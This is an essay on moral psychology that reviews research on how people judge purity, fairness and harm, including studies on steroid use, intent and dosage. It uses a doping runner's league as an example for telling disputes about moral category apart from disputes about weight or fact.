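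Participants reacted differently to the two groups of acts. The health-related acts made them feel disgusted and "grossed out", but few thought that these acts tainted the soul. The other acts aroused little emotion, but participants were somewhat more likely to see them as tainting. Even so, 36 of the 80 participants said that none of the acts they read about tainted the soul. In later studies, participants found acts that harmed other people both more disgusting and more tainting than the supposedly impure ones. Disgust and taint therefore don't reliably identify impure acts, though most of the earlier experiments used one or the other to do so.

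Participants also rated the acts as close to morally neutral. Earlier researchers had often used scales that started at "not at all wrong", so even a careless answer above the lowest point counted as condemnation. Kollareth and colleagues used a seven-point scale from extremely moral to extremely immoral, with 4 as neutral. Both groups of acts averaged between 4.4 and 4.5. Nine of the thirteen acts fell short of "barely immoral", and only one, cooking and eating one's dog after it had died naturally, was rated reliably worse than that.

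Some of the examples were weak. It's hard to imagine anyone condemning Frank, an invented character, for wearing unmatched clothes. But the researchers took their examples from work that defended purity as a category, so the weakness is partly a flaw in that work. The results also suggest that league members who object on grounds of purity may have different objections. One may recoil from a foreign substance in the body, while another may think the runner has betrayed something sacred in the sport. Learning that the substance occurs naturally in food might reassure the first but would be irrelevant to the second.

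Near-neutral ratings suggest that people also disagree about whether an act is a moral matter at all. Social domain theory, which grew out of research on how children learn right from wrong, distinguishes moral, conventional, and prudential violations. A moral violation, such as hitting someone, is wrong even where everybody permits it. A conventional violation, such as wearing the wrong clothes to school, is wrong only because of a rule, and a prudential violation harms only the person who commits it.

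Social domain theory and moral foundations theory can be read as answers to different questions, though they are usually seen as rivals. Social domain theory describes what people believe about an act once they count it as a moral wrong, and moral foundations theory describes which acts different people count as moral wrongs. A test on some 250 Americans supports this reading. The more conservative participants were, the more likely they were to judge disloyal, disobedient and impure acts wrong even in an imagined country whose people had all agreed to allow them. Conservatives seem to have shared liberals' idea of a moral wrong but applied it to more acts.

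### Why people object to steroids

The evidence closest to the runner's case comes from *What's wrong with using steroids?* (Landy, Walco and Bartels, 2017), which reports 13 studies with American participants. Most earlier researchers had assumed that people oppose doping because it is unfair. In the first study, 150 people read about Joe, a professional baseball player who starts taking steroids. When no other player took them, participants rated his conduct at 7.64 on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant "moderately wrong". When every other player took them too, so that Joe gained no advantage, the rating fell only to 5.88.

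Participants also explained their ratings in writing. Fairness accounted for 56% of the reasons when Joe had an advantage and 20% when he had none. Of the 58 people who thought his steroid use was at least moderately wrong even without an advantage, 23 argued that it isn't acceptable just because everyone does it, while 17 pointed to a rule or law against it. Both groups condemned the same act, but in the terms of social domain theory, the first treated it as a moral violation and the second as a breach of convention.

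Landy and colleagues then tested ten other possible reasons, one at a time, on 2,620 people. Only two had a reliable effect. Wrongness ratings fell from 6.18 to 3.23 when the story said that steroids broke no law or league rule, and from 6.66 to 5.02 when it said that the steroid carried no risk to health. A steroid derived from chemicals found in the human body seemed slightly less wrong than one derived from laboratory chemicals, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

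To test bodily purity, they compared steroids with banned gloves that helped Joe just as much by improving his grip. Participants understood that the gloves didn't alter his body, but rated the two almost identically, at 5.56 for steroids and 5.57 for gloves. On average, then, altering the body didn't make using a banned aid seem more wrong, which counts against the idea that most people see doping as bodily defilement. The averages don't rule out a minority who do. The comparison also doesn't test the view that cheating soils the sport, because someone who holds that view could object to the gloves just as much.

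A larger study of 824 people combined the factors that had mattered, and some of its versions resemble the runner's situation. The table gives the average wrongness ratings, on the same 1-to-9 scale, for the versions in which the steroid was legal and carried no health risk.

| League rule | Joe gains an advantage | Joe gains no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Steroids banned | 6.84 | 6.00 |
| Steroids permitted | 4.04 | 2.81 |

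Removing the advantage while keeping the ban lowered the rating by less than a point. Lifting the ban when there was no advantage lowered it by more than three points. When the steroid was also illegal, the rating for the banned version without an advantage rose from 6.00 to 6.92. The pattern was similar but weaker in a final study, about a student taking stimulants for a competitive class.

Joe gained no advantage because all his rivals were taking steroids too, whereas the runner's rivals kept to the ban. The wider complaint of unfairness, about shirking a shared burden, therefore doesn't apply to Joe. Participants still condemned him, and most seem to have objected to breaking a legitimate rule as such. That objection would probably fall under authority in moral foundations theory and under deference in morality-as-cooperation. If the runner's league resembles these participants, its largest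 group may object on grounds of neither fairness nor purity. Few participants seem to have held a purity objection that would outlast the ban, since the rating fell to 2.81 once the league permitted steroids.

Two research assistants read the 198 written explanations from Landy and colleagues' first study of why an act was wrong, and assigned each to one of a dozen categories, to "other" or to "uninterpretable". They agreed on 125 of them, or 63%. The researchers then brought in a third reader and kept any label that two of the three had chosen, but 21 explanations still had no usable label. Careful readers can disagree about which category people had in mind, even when those people have explained their reasons in writing.

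## What changes when an act's category changes?

Many psychologists think people judge different kinds of wrong by different rules, so a fact that excuses a harmful act may do little to excuse an impure one. If they are right, two members of the runner's league who care equally about fairness and purity could still reach different verdicts if one calls the doping unfair and the other calls it impure, because they would consider different facts. If the same rules applied to every kind of wrong, the choice of category would hardly matter once the league had agreed how bad the doping was.

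### Whether ignorance excuses

Someone might serve peanuts to a cousin without knowing the cousin is allergic, or sleep with a stranger who turns out to be a long-lost sibling. *When ignorance is no excuse* (Young and Saxe, 2011) compared accidents like these with deliberate versions of the same acts. Each of 241 participants read one short story and rated how wrong the act was, from 1 to 7. These were the average ratings:

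| Act | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harming someone | 2.05 | 6.68 |
| Incest | 4.24 | 6.03 |
| Consuming dog meat or urine | 5.28 | 6.29 |

Ignorance lowered the rating by 4.63 points for harm, but by only 1.79 for incest and 1.01 for taboo food and drink.

Bad intentions also counted for less in the incest stories. Participants rated a failed attempt to harm someone at 6.00, but rated sex with someone wrongly believed to be a sibling at only 4.20. When the other person really was a sibling and a fire alarm interrupted the couple just before they had sex, the rating rose to 5.65. The reason an attempt failed made no difference to ratings in the harm stories. Young and Saxe concluded that judgements of harm depend mostly on what the person intended, while judgements of purity depend more on what happened or nearly happened. Some of these comparisons involved only about twenty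 people, so the figures for failed attempts are rough.

Other researchers have reproduced the main result about accidents. Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, repeated one of the experiments with 383 participants and found a slightly larger effect than the original. *When ignorance is no excuse*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records a successful replication of four of the experiments. Dungan and Young (2019) note that the difference also appeared across eight small-scale societies.

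However, a replication that reuses the original stories also reuses any faults in them. Sweetman and Newman used one story about poisoning a cousin and one about incest, and they acknowledge that two stories can't represent all harmful and impure acts. *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations* (Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur) returned to the question using acts that provoke disgust. A later review, *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), reports that intent matters equally for disgusting and harmful acts when the stories give matching information about it. The review reports the same result from Iran, where purity is a prominent moral concern.

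The reviewers suggest that earlier researchers confused a feeling with a judgement. Anyone who watched a stabbing would feel horror whether or not it was an accident, but would judge the person holding the knife very differently in the two cases. Likewise, people may still feel disgust at incest after learning that the siblings didn't know they were related, without thinking the siblings did wrong.

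Young and Saxe had partly anticipated this. They asked one group how disgusting and how wrong the acts were, and the two ratings followed different patterns. They also asked separate groups how much the person in each story knew, controlled and intended, and found no reliable difference between accidental harm and accidental incest. But each of those groups had only 80 people divided among four stories, so they could have missed a modest difference. The finding that people excuse accidental incest less readily than accidental poisoning is easy to reproduce, but it is much less certain that the purity category explains it.

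### How much of it there was

Most people think it worse to punch twenty people than to punch one. In *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, Rottman and Young (2019) tested whether impure acts also get worse with quantity. They asked 177 Americans to rate the wrongness of 16 acts from 0 to 100. Each act had a small and a large version, described with the same pairs of words for harmful and impure acts. For example, a person threw a small or large rock at a farm animal, or ate a small or large amount of flesh from a corpse.

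The larger version raised the rating by 14.6 points for harmful acts and by 4.2 for impure ones. In a second study, the increases were 12.0 and 2.9. In a third, which used tiny quantities such as a drop or a teaspoon of urine in a colleague's drink, they were 9.4 and 4.4. Rottman and Young propose that people who judge an act by purity mainly want to know whether any impurity occurred. On this view, one occasion may be enough for nearly full condemnation. The fire alarm story does not fit this view well, because no incest took place in either kind of failed attempt, yet participants judged the one that came closer to incest more harshly.

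Adetula, Forscher and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, repeated the work with 783 participants from Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania. They first reanalysed the American data, because the original statistical model had not let the effect of quantity vary between people or between acts, which makes chance results look too convincing. With the correction, the third American study no longer gave a significant result, but the three studies together still did. The effect of quantity was about 7.7 points larger for harm than for purity.

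In the African sample, a larger quantity raised the average rating for harmful acts from 79.3 to 84.8, but for impure acts only from 86.6 to 87.5. The gap between these increases was 4.6 points, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 8.1. Ratings of impure acts were already near the top of the scale, so some participants had little room to condemn the larger ones more strongly.

The same participants rated how harmful each act was, and these ratings allow a different explanation. A larger quantity clearly raised the harm ratings for the harmful acts (from 76.5 to 83.9) but only slightly raised them for the impure acts (from 77.8 to 79.5). A supporter of dyadic morality could argue that participants applied one rule throughout, condemning an act more when the extra quantity did extra harm. Spraying more of a dangerous chemical over a neighbourhood puts more people at risk, whereas spraying more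 cow's blood on a crucifix may not hurt anyone further. The finding that quantity matters less for impure acts has held up fairly well, but it doesn't by itself establish that people judge purity by a separate rule.

### The person, the price and the repair

A category may also affect whether people judge the act or the person who did it. Rottman and Young cite evidence that people tend to attribute harmful acts to the situation and impure acts to lasting traits of the person. They also cite an experiment in which participants thought that imagining a harmful act in a fictional setting was much less wrong than doing it, but judged someone who imagined an impure act to be nearly as bad as someone who did it.

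Judgements of an act and of the person who did it can differ even where purity plays no part. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study in which participants thought a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his or her own likeness had a worse character than one who asked for a cash bonus, although they considered neither request wrong. An opinion of someone's character can then affect beliefs about that person's intentions. In another study, participants attributed a more reckless or selfish state of mind to a driver who crashed while speeding home to hide cocaine than to one who was speeding home to hide an anniversary present. A league member who thinks doping reveals a corrupt person may similarly start to doubt the runner's account of why they took the substance.

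Some values also seem to forbid exchange. The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguished taboo trade-offs, between a sacred value and an ordinary one such as money, from tragic trade-offs, between two sacred values. In one of his experiments, a hospital administrator must decide whether to spend a million dollars to save a boy's life. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even if he saved the boy. They thought better of him for deliberating at length when he had to choose between two children. Boots (2025), in *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity*, summarises this work as evidence that people consider more than harm in such choices.

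However, taboo trade-offs don't divide neatly into harm and purity. The boy's death would be an obvious harm, yet people still object to weighing it against money. Alan Fiske and Tetlock argued in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997) that the objection depends on the relationship. People accept prices between a buyer and a seller but take offence when someone puts a price on what family members owe each other. So a league member who refuses to let the runner pay a fine instead of serving a suspension may hold purity sacred, but could just as well think that club membership shouldn't be for sale.

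There is less evidence about how an act's category affects whether the wrongdoer can make amends. In Quintilian's temple case, a thief could pay back twice the sum, but no payment would save a man guilty of sacrilege. Myers (2022) argues in a doctoral thesis that people respond to harm with "partner control", punishing the wrongdoer so that he or she behaves better in future, and to impurity with "partner choice", looking for somebody else to deal with. If Myers is right, people who see an act as harmful may accept a penalty followed by a fresh start, while people who see it as defiling may want the wrongdoer to leave.

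Rottman and Young also wonder whether people think a large harm needs much more repair than a small one, but a large impurity needs only slightly more than a trace. They offer this as a possible explanation of their results but did not test it.

### Impure or merely odd?

*Impure or Just Weird?* (2015), by Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney, offers a simpler explanation for many of these differences. They found that the impure acts in earlier experiments were odder and less severe than the harmful acts. Ratings of harm and impurity also correlated above 0.86 (1 is a perfect correlation), so researchers can hardly tell which of the two a participant was responding to. The supposed rules of purity might then be rules about strange or minor wrongs. Chelsea Schein and Gray later compared building a theory of morality on such acts to building a theory of mammals on the platypus.

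Sweetman and Newman explain how oddness could produce the result about intent. A reader picturing siblings unknowingly having sex may be so distracted by the strange situation that they give little attention to what the siblings knew. A dinner guest's allergy would not distract the reader in this way. On this account, ignorance would matter less in any sufficiently bizarre story, even one with nothing impure in it.

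The objection is weaker against the work on quantity. Rottman and Young chose harmful and impure acts that people found about equally wrong, which answers the complaint about severity. In their second study, the average harm and impurity ratings of the 16 acts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06, though the correlation rose to 0.45 with the new acts in the third study. People can therefore tell harm from impurity when the examples differ enough. But the researchers picked half of the acts for their harm and half for their impurity, so we can't infer from these correlations how often the two go together in ordinary life.

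They did not match the acts for oddness, because they regarded oddness as part of what makes an act impure. Oddness is hard to remove from impure acts, so Boots added it to harmful ones. In one story, a person captures hungry bears from a bicycle-riding circus act and releases them inside an elementary school. A pilot group of 176 people helped select odd harmful acts about as strange as the impure acts and about as harmful as the ordinary harmful acts. Another 314 people then rated small and large versions of all three kinds of act from 1 to 100.

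| Kind of act | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Odd harm | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Impurity | 73.4 | 75.3 |

Quantity mattered almost as much for the odd harmful acts as for the ordinary ones, but hardly at all for the impure acts. Boots estimates that oddness reduced the influence of quantity by 3.2 points, compared with a gap of 10.4 points between ordinary harm and impurity. Oddness might therefore explain about a third of the gap, but to explain all of it, oddness would need to have a much stronger effect in impure acts than in harmful ones.

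This study was a master's project, and its statistical model has the same weakness that Adetula and colleagues found in the original studies, so its estimates are probably less certain than they look. It also varied only quantity, so it doesn't show that people would excuse an odd accidental harm as readily as an ordinary one, and oddness remains a reasonable explanation for the disputed findings about intent. The study doesn't rule out the harm-based explanation either, since a second corpse may add less harm than a second bear.

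### Changing the category and keeping the act

Poisoning and incest may differ in many ways besides their category. A better test than comparing them would keep the act the same and change only the value people have in mind.

Reporting a colleague's wrongdoing can seem fair to the people it affects and disloyal to the colleague. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young led some participants to endorse fairness over loyalty and others the reverse. The fairness group was more willing to report unethical behaviour. In a further study, leading people to endorse fairness over loyalty also increased actual whistleblowing in an online marketplace. When participants described decisions from their own lives, they tended to cite fairness as their reason for reporting and loyalty as their reason for staying silent.

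In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that American appeals to protect the environment relied largely on the moral category of harm and care. When they wrote an appeal that changed the category to purity, presenting pollution as contamination, the usual difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared. This technique, called moral reframing, argues for a position in terms of a value the audience already holds.

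These experiments avoid the comparison between ordinary and bizarre acts, but they don't isolate the effect of category membership. The participants who endorsed fairness may have already agreed that reporting a colleague is both fair and disloyal, and given fairness more weight for a while. Feinberg and Willer's purity message also drew readers' attention to filth and contamination, which a message about damage might not emphasize. Readers could respond to those details without reclassifying anything. The whistleblowing studies are therefore good evidence that people's choices depend on which value they have just been thinking about, but weaker evidence that changing an act's category is enough to change their verdict on it.

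### Which facts matter for the runner

Nearly all the evidence on intent and quantity comes from comparisons of purity with harm, so applying it to fairness requires some guesswork. The table uses a narrow definition of unfairness, which requires an advantage. Its entries are predictions about what league members would want to know, and the evidence behind the purity entries varies greatly in strength.

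| Fact | If the wrong is an unfair advantage | If the wrong is defilement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the runner knew about the substance | Ignorance should excuse a good deal | Ignorance may excuse less, but the evidence conflicts |
| How much the runner took, and how often | Matters if more of it would help more | One dose may be nearly as bad as several |
| Race times and lost places | Decisive | Mostly irrelevant |
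| The runner's character | Matters mainly for predicting a repeat | May become the main subject |
| An offer to pay a fine | Acceptable if it removes any gain | May seem to put a price on the sport |
| What would put things right | Correcting the result, if it changed | Perhaps a period away from the league |

The runner took the substance knowingly, so ignorance is no defence. It would be a defence for a second runner who had swallowed the same substance in a contaminated food supplement. Members concerned with advantage might want to let that runner off, but might still correct the result if the substance had helped. Members concerned with defilement might still feel that something had entered the runner's body that should not be there. But according to Kupfer and colleagues' review, that feeling needn't become a judgement that the runner did wrong.

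The league might also punish the second runner for reasons unrelated to purity. Many legal systems have strict liability offences, for which a court can convict without proving a guilty state of mind. Kupfer and colleagues mention selling alcohol to a minor and breaching building codes. Lawmakers defend such rules partly because states of mind are hard to prove, and partly because the rules put the burden of care on whoever can best avoid the risk. A small league that can't investigate every story about a supplement has the same practical reason to ignore the excuse.

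The number of doses separates the two readings more clearly. Suppose the runner took the substance once, a teammate took it every week for a season, and neither benefited. Someone who objects to defilement may want similar penalties for both. Someone who objects to unfair advantage might also treat them alike, but because neither gained anything. The teammate's extra doses would clearly make the unfairness worse only if the substance had worked.

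The league's committee has also asked for a penalty, while in most of these experiments people judged only how wrong an act was. Kupfer and colleagues report that people base judgements of wrongness mainly on intentions, but give outcomes much more weight when deciding on blame and punishment. The runner knowingly broke the ban, and nothing bad came of it. One member could therefore call the doping seriously wrong while another recommends only a warning, even if they agree on its category and on what happened.

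## How can a dispute about category be told from one about weight or fact?

Two officials of the runner's league may want different penalties because they disagree about what happened. They may also agree on the facts but put the doping in different categories, or agree on the category but disagree about how much it matters. The league's assistant needs to know which kind of dispute it faces. More evidence can settle a dispute about fact, but not one about what "unfair" covers, which calls for a definition, or one about how much unfairness matters, which may call for a vote.

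### Weight times membership

A toy model makes the difference exact. Suppose an official scores an act's wrongness by multiplying the weight of each value category by the act's membership in it, then adding up the results:

wrongness = Σ (weight × membership)

Weights and memberships run from 0 to 1, and each official's weights add up to 1. This is only an illustration. People probably don't add up wrongs so neatly, and if purity leaves less room for excuses than harm does, a category also affects which facts count.

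Officials A and B both give fairness a weight of 0.7 and purity a weight of 0.3. A thinks the doping was very unfair (0.9) and hardly impure (0.2), while B thinks it was hardly unfair (0.2) but very impure (0.9). The runner gained no advantage, so A must hold the wider view of fairness, which counts shirking a shared burden as unfair.

- A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69
- B: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

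Official C agrees with A about both memberships, but gives fairness a weight of 0.3 and purity 0.7.

- C: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

B and C reach the same score, although B disagrees with A only about membership and C disagrees with A only about weight. The assistant therefore can't distinguish the two disputes by the scores alone. It has to ask each official how unfair and how impure they think the doping was, separately from how wrong they think it was.

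With those answers, it can split the gap between any two officials, here numbered 1 and 2, using an identity in which w is weight and m is membership:

V₁ − V₂ = Σ ½(w₁ + w₂)(m₁ − m₂) + Σ ½(m₁ + m₂)(w₁ − w₂)

The sum containing m₁ − m₂ is the part of the gap due to membership, and the sum containing w₁ − w₂ is the part due to weight. For A and B, membership accounts for the whole gap of 0.28, and for A and C, weight does.

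Equal scores can also hide a disagreement. Official D shares B's memberships and C's weights, and scores the doping at 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69, the same as A. A and D would propose the same penalty while disagreeing about what was wrong with the act and which kind of wrong matters more. Both sums in the identity are zero because the differences over fairness cancel the differences over purity. The assistant would notice the disagreement only by looking at each category separately.

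When two officials differ on both membership and weight, how much of the gap is attributed to each depends partly on a convention. Official E gives the two categories equal weight and rates the doping 0.5 for unfairness and 0.6 for impurity, which makes 0.55. The gap between A and E is 0.14, and the identity splits it into 0.08 for membership and 0.06 for weight. But that split comes from averaging the two officials' numbers. The difference in membership accounts for 0.16 if measured with A's weights, which is more than the whole gap, and for nothing if measured with E's. Averaging is a reasonable compromise, but there may be no single right answer to how much of a mixed dispute is about category.

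### Agreeing on the facts

An obvious test is to get both sides to agree on every relevant fact and see whether they still disagree. If they don't, the dispute was factual. But some of the facts may be ones that only one side believes in.

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller published a study in 1987 comparing moral judgements in Bhubaneswar, India, and a middle-class part of Chicago. One of their cases was a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that the Americans saw nothing wrong with this, while the orthodox Hindus considered it a serious moral wrong, not just a breach of custom. Shweder and his co-workers took this as evidence that some cultures recognize moral wrongs that involve no harm, injustice or violation of rights.

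Elliot Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig, who work in social domain theory, replied that the two groups held different beliefs about fish. People in Bhubaneswar thought of it as a "hot" food that would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite. She might then have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this account, both groups use the same category, harm, but the Americans don't believe there is a victim.

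The reply is a good one. If it is right, anyone in Bhubaneswar who came to believe that fish had no such effect would stop objecting. But some dispute about category may remain. Two people could agree that the husband's spirit exists and is watching, yet disagree about whether his widow wrongs him by sleeping with someone else. They would be disagreeing about what counts as an offence against a husband, and no further fact about fish or spirits would resolve that.

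Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to deal with hidden harm by asking about it. They interviewed richer and poorer people in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. The 180 adults heard five stories of offensive but supposedly harmless acts, such as cutting up a flag to clean a bathroom or eating the family dog. After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, who and how, and whether it would be all right for a country to have such a custom.

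Some people did find victims, and a few said the flag itself was harmed. But the six groups differed greatly in their judgements, even though they didn't differ reliably in how often they saw harm. Poorer adults in Recife said the acts would be wrong in any country 70% of the time, compared with 14% for students at an elite university in Philadelphia. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the cases that a participant had explicitly called both harmless and offensive, the figures were 76% and 10%, so the two groups still disagreed when they agreed that nobody was hurt.

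This counts against a purely factual explanation, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the wider cross-cultural question open. Haidt and colleagues did not ask whether the acts would still be wrong if an authority permitted them, which social domain theorists treat as an essential part of the test for a moral judgement. In two later studies, Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's and again found that people treated acts they called harmless as moral wrongs.

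A clear result on this test can rule out a dispute that is wholly about fact, but it can't distinguish a dispute about category from one about weight. The Philadelphia students may have thought that cutting up a flag shows no disrespect, or they may have thought it was disrespectful but not cared.

### Who can be a victim

In *Moral Disagreement across Politics*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues make a more recent argument similar to Turiel's reply, this time about American politics. Drawing on dyadic morality, they argue that liberals and conservatives both condemn what they see as harmful, but have different beliefs about who or what is especially easy to harm. They call these beliefs "assumptions of vulnerability" and treat them as beliefs about how the world is, and so as neither moral nor immoral in themselves.

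In one study, 381 Americans rated how vulnerable twenty targets were and, separately, how immoral it would be to hurt them. Liberals rated animals and convicted criminals, among others, as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher ratings to fetuses, God and corporations. Vulnerability ratings predicted immorality ratings about equally well whatever a person's politics. In the model's terms, the two sides appear to weigh harm alike but disagree about the facts that decide whether an act is harmful.

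Another study asked 400 people about six disputed acts, including detaining immigrants and burning the American flag. Adding vulnerability ratings to political orientation explained another 10 or 11 percentage points of the variation in condemnation. Orientation still clearly predicted condemnation, though its coefficient fell from 0.47 to 0.29 for the acts that liberals tend to condemn and from 0.39 to 0.26 for those that conservatives tend to condemn. A later version of the research, published by Womick, Kubin and colleagues as *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, has twelve studies and reports that vulnerability usually explains the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations do.

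Goya-Tocchetto told the University at Buffalo that disagreement stems from these assumptions rather than from fundamentally different values. The figures for the six acts don't fully support that claim, because they leave much of the political difference unexplained. The claim also depends on the vulnerability ratings being measures of beliefs about facts. The ratings are answers to questions about whether a target is especially vulnerable to "being harmed", "mistreatment" or "victimization", and "mistreatment" is already close to a moral word. Someone who thinks it wrong to burn a flag could reasonably say that flags are vulnerable to mistreatment without holding any unusual factual belief about flags.

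Womick and colleagues tested whether people who call a flag vulnerable mean it literally. They asked 396 Americans to rate, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various things were and how far they were alive or had a mind. The flag and the Bible together averaged 2.38 for vulnerability, well above a frying pan and a block of concrete (1.36), but only 1.40 for being alive, against 1.06 for the pan and the concrete. Conservatives rated the sacred objects higher on both scales, but seeing them as alive accounted for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing them as vulnerable. A few people may think that a flag can suffer, but many others may call it vulnerable because they think certain treatment of it is wrong. If so, the dispute is partly about category.

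### Banning the disputed word

Some disputes about category are only about words. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) recalls William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They all know how both moved, and they have nothing left to argue about once someone distinguishes the two meanings of "go round".

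Chalmers proposes a test in which the two sides stop using the troublesome word, without having to define it, and look for another sentence they still disagree about. That sentence has to be part of the original dispute, meaning roughly that settling it would also settle the original question. If they find one, their dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably wholly verbal. They may have to repeat the process if the new sentence contains another suspicious word.

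Suppose one official says that a runner cheated and another denies it. When they describe the case without the words "cheated" and "unfair", they agree that the runner gained no advantage but broke a ban that the other runners obeyed. If they also agree that the runner should get a warning, they were only arguing over a word. If one still wants a suspension, the dispute is real, and they can now state it as a disagreement about how serious it is to break a shared ban without gaining anything.

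That question sounds like one about weight, although the officials began by disagreeing about membership. Banning the word replaced the broad category of unfairness with two narrower ones, gaining an advantage and shirking a shared burden. The officials agree which of these the act belongs to, so they can only dispute how much that category matters. Whether a disagreement is about membership or weight can therefore depend on how finely the categories are divided. If a league's rules refer only to "unfair conduct", the officials' disagreement is about membership.

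The test also works on disputes between researchers. In 1991, Turiel and two co-authors found that many American students thought incest was wrong everywhere, regardless of the law, but did not justify this by appeal to harm, justice or rights. Their answers met Turiel's own criteria for a moral judgement, but he and his co-authors still reserved the word "moral" for more typical cases. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, this was a choice of terminology. If so, Turiel and Haidt could agree on what these students think about incest and differ only over what to call it.

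One of the limits Chalmers describes is vocabulary exhaustion, where a person runs out of words. Someone who thinks the runner defiled the sport might be unable to state the objection once "pure", "clean", "sacred" and "defile" are barred. Chalmers warns that this doesn't make the dispute empty, since a language with only one moral word would still allow real moral disagreement. The assistant shouldn't assume that a member who falls silent at this point has no objection.

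The choice of word can also have consequences. If the league's rules impose a season's suspension for "cheating" and a warning for "a breach of the rules", the officials can't drop the word even if they agree about everything else. Quintilian's accuser and accused were in that position, because the accused's life depended on the meaning of "sacrilege". Many disputes are also only partly verbal, so finding a confusion over words doesn't rule out other disagreements. It also leaves open whether one of the two definitions can be the right one.

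### Changing one feature

Fairness and purity respond to different facts, so it should be possible to change a fact that matters to only one of them. If the league had permitted the substance, there would be no shared burden to shirk, so the act's membership in fairness would fall to zero while its membership in purity stayed the same. The table gives the model's predicted scores for this case and for a runner's short cut, which all four officials consider completely unfair and not at all impure.

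| Official | Disagrees with A about | The doping | The doping, if permitted | Taking a short cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| B | Membership | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| C | Weight | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| D | Both | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

Lifting the ban exposes the false agreement between A and D. It also separates B from C, who had given the same verdict, but it doesn't show why the two differ. B's score falls by 0.14, which is a weight of 0.7 multiplied by a membership of 0.2. A weight of 0.2 and a membership of 0.7 would produce the same fall.

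When an act belongs to only one category, as the short cut does, its score in the model is the weight of that category. B's score of 0.70 for the short cut shows that B cares about fairness as much as A does, so the two must disagree about whether the doping was unfair. C's score of 0.30 shows that C cares less about fairness in general. An assistant could therefore start with clear cases before turning to the disputed one, much as Quintilian's accuser and accused both accepted that stealing a sacred object is sacrilege.

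Few features matter to only one category. If the league permitted the substance, the complaint about a shared burden would disappear, but so would any objection to disobeying the league, and disobedience seems to be what troubled many participants in Landy and colleagues' steroid experiments. Replacing a synthetic drug with a natural one might reassure someone worried about the runner's health as well as someone worried about bodily purity. The assistant would therefore need to vary several features and ask about more than two categories.

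Clear cases can also mislead, because the model doesn't represent severity separately. A short cut of ten metres is as clearly unfair as one of ten kilometres, but it isn't as bad. If officials picture different short cuts, the assistant will mistake a difference in what they imagined for a difference in weight.

### What surveys leave out

Researchers who study whole populations face the same difficulty. In one experiment, 3,973 people in Britain and the United States read brief descriptions of wrongs in pairs and chose the worse one. The wrongs included a man lying about how many days he had taken off work and a man leaving his dog out in the rain as a punishment. People on the left and the right ranked the 74 wrongs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. When 2,321 Americans instead compared general statements from the older moral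 foundations questionnaire, the correlation between left and right was only 0.37.

Ideology therefore explains little about how people rank concrete wrongs, even though it is related to which principles they say matter. This is a good reason to distrust the weights people report in the abstract. It is weaker evidence that people agree about categories, because participants gave only verdicts, and A and D show how matching verdicts can hide a disagreement. The descriptions also came from the standard moral foundations scenarios, which leave out overtly political acts and the acts whose category raters disagreed about most.

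*A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality* (Over and Greenberg), a study by the organization Clearer Thinking, looked at individuals instead of political groups. In the study, 359 Americans each rated the immorality of about 130 of 323 scenarios. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, had scored every scenario on 38 moral principles, and a human decided the score where the models disagreed more than slightly. The researchers then used regression to find the weights on these principles that best predicted each participant's ratings. They eventually reduced the 38 principles to 15, including unfairness, loyalty and impurity.

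In effect, the table of AI scores sets the same category memberships for everyone, and only the weights vary from person to person. The method therefore can't detect when two participants put an act in different categories. Any such difference ends up either in the weights or in the large share of variation that the model doesn't explain. For the median participant, the final model accounted for 47% of the differences between ratings.

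Over's *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* reports that, in the dog-eating case, 45 participants whose weights for impurity and social taboos were both above zero rated the act's immorality at 4.2 out of 5 on average. The 15 participants with zero weight for both gave it an average of 1.5. Over takes this as support for the idea that people hold different moral principles, but acknowledges that the model is a simplification.

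A zero weight for impurity means only that the AI models' impurity scores didn't help to predict that person's judgements. Over and Greenberg point out that another, overlapping principle may already have covered the concern. The person may also care a great deal about purity but draw its boundary differently from the models. Someone who thinks that flags and temples can be defiled but that food can't would get a low weight if the models had scored acts involving food as impure and acts involving flags and temples as not. The study would then report a dispute about category as indifference to purity.

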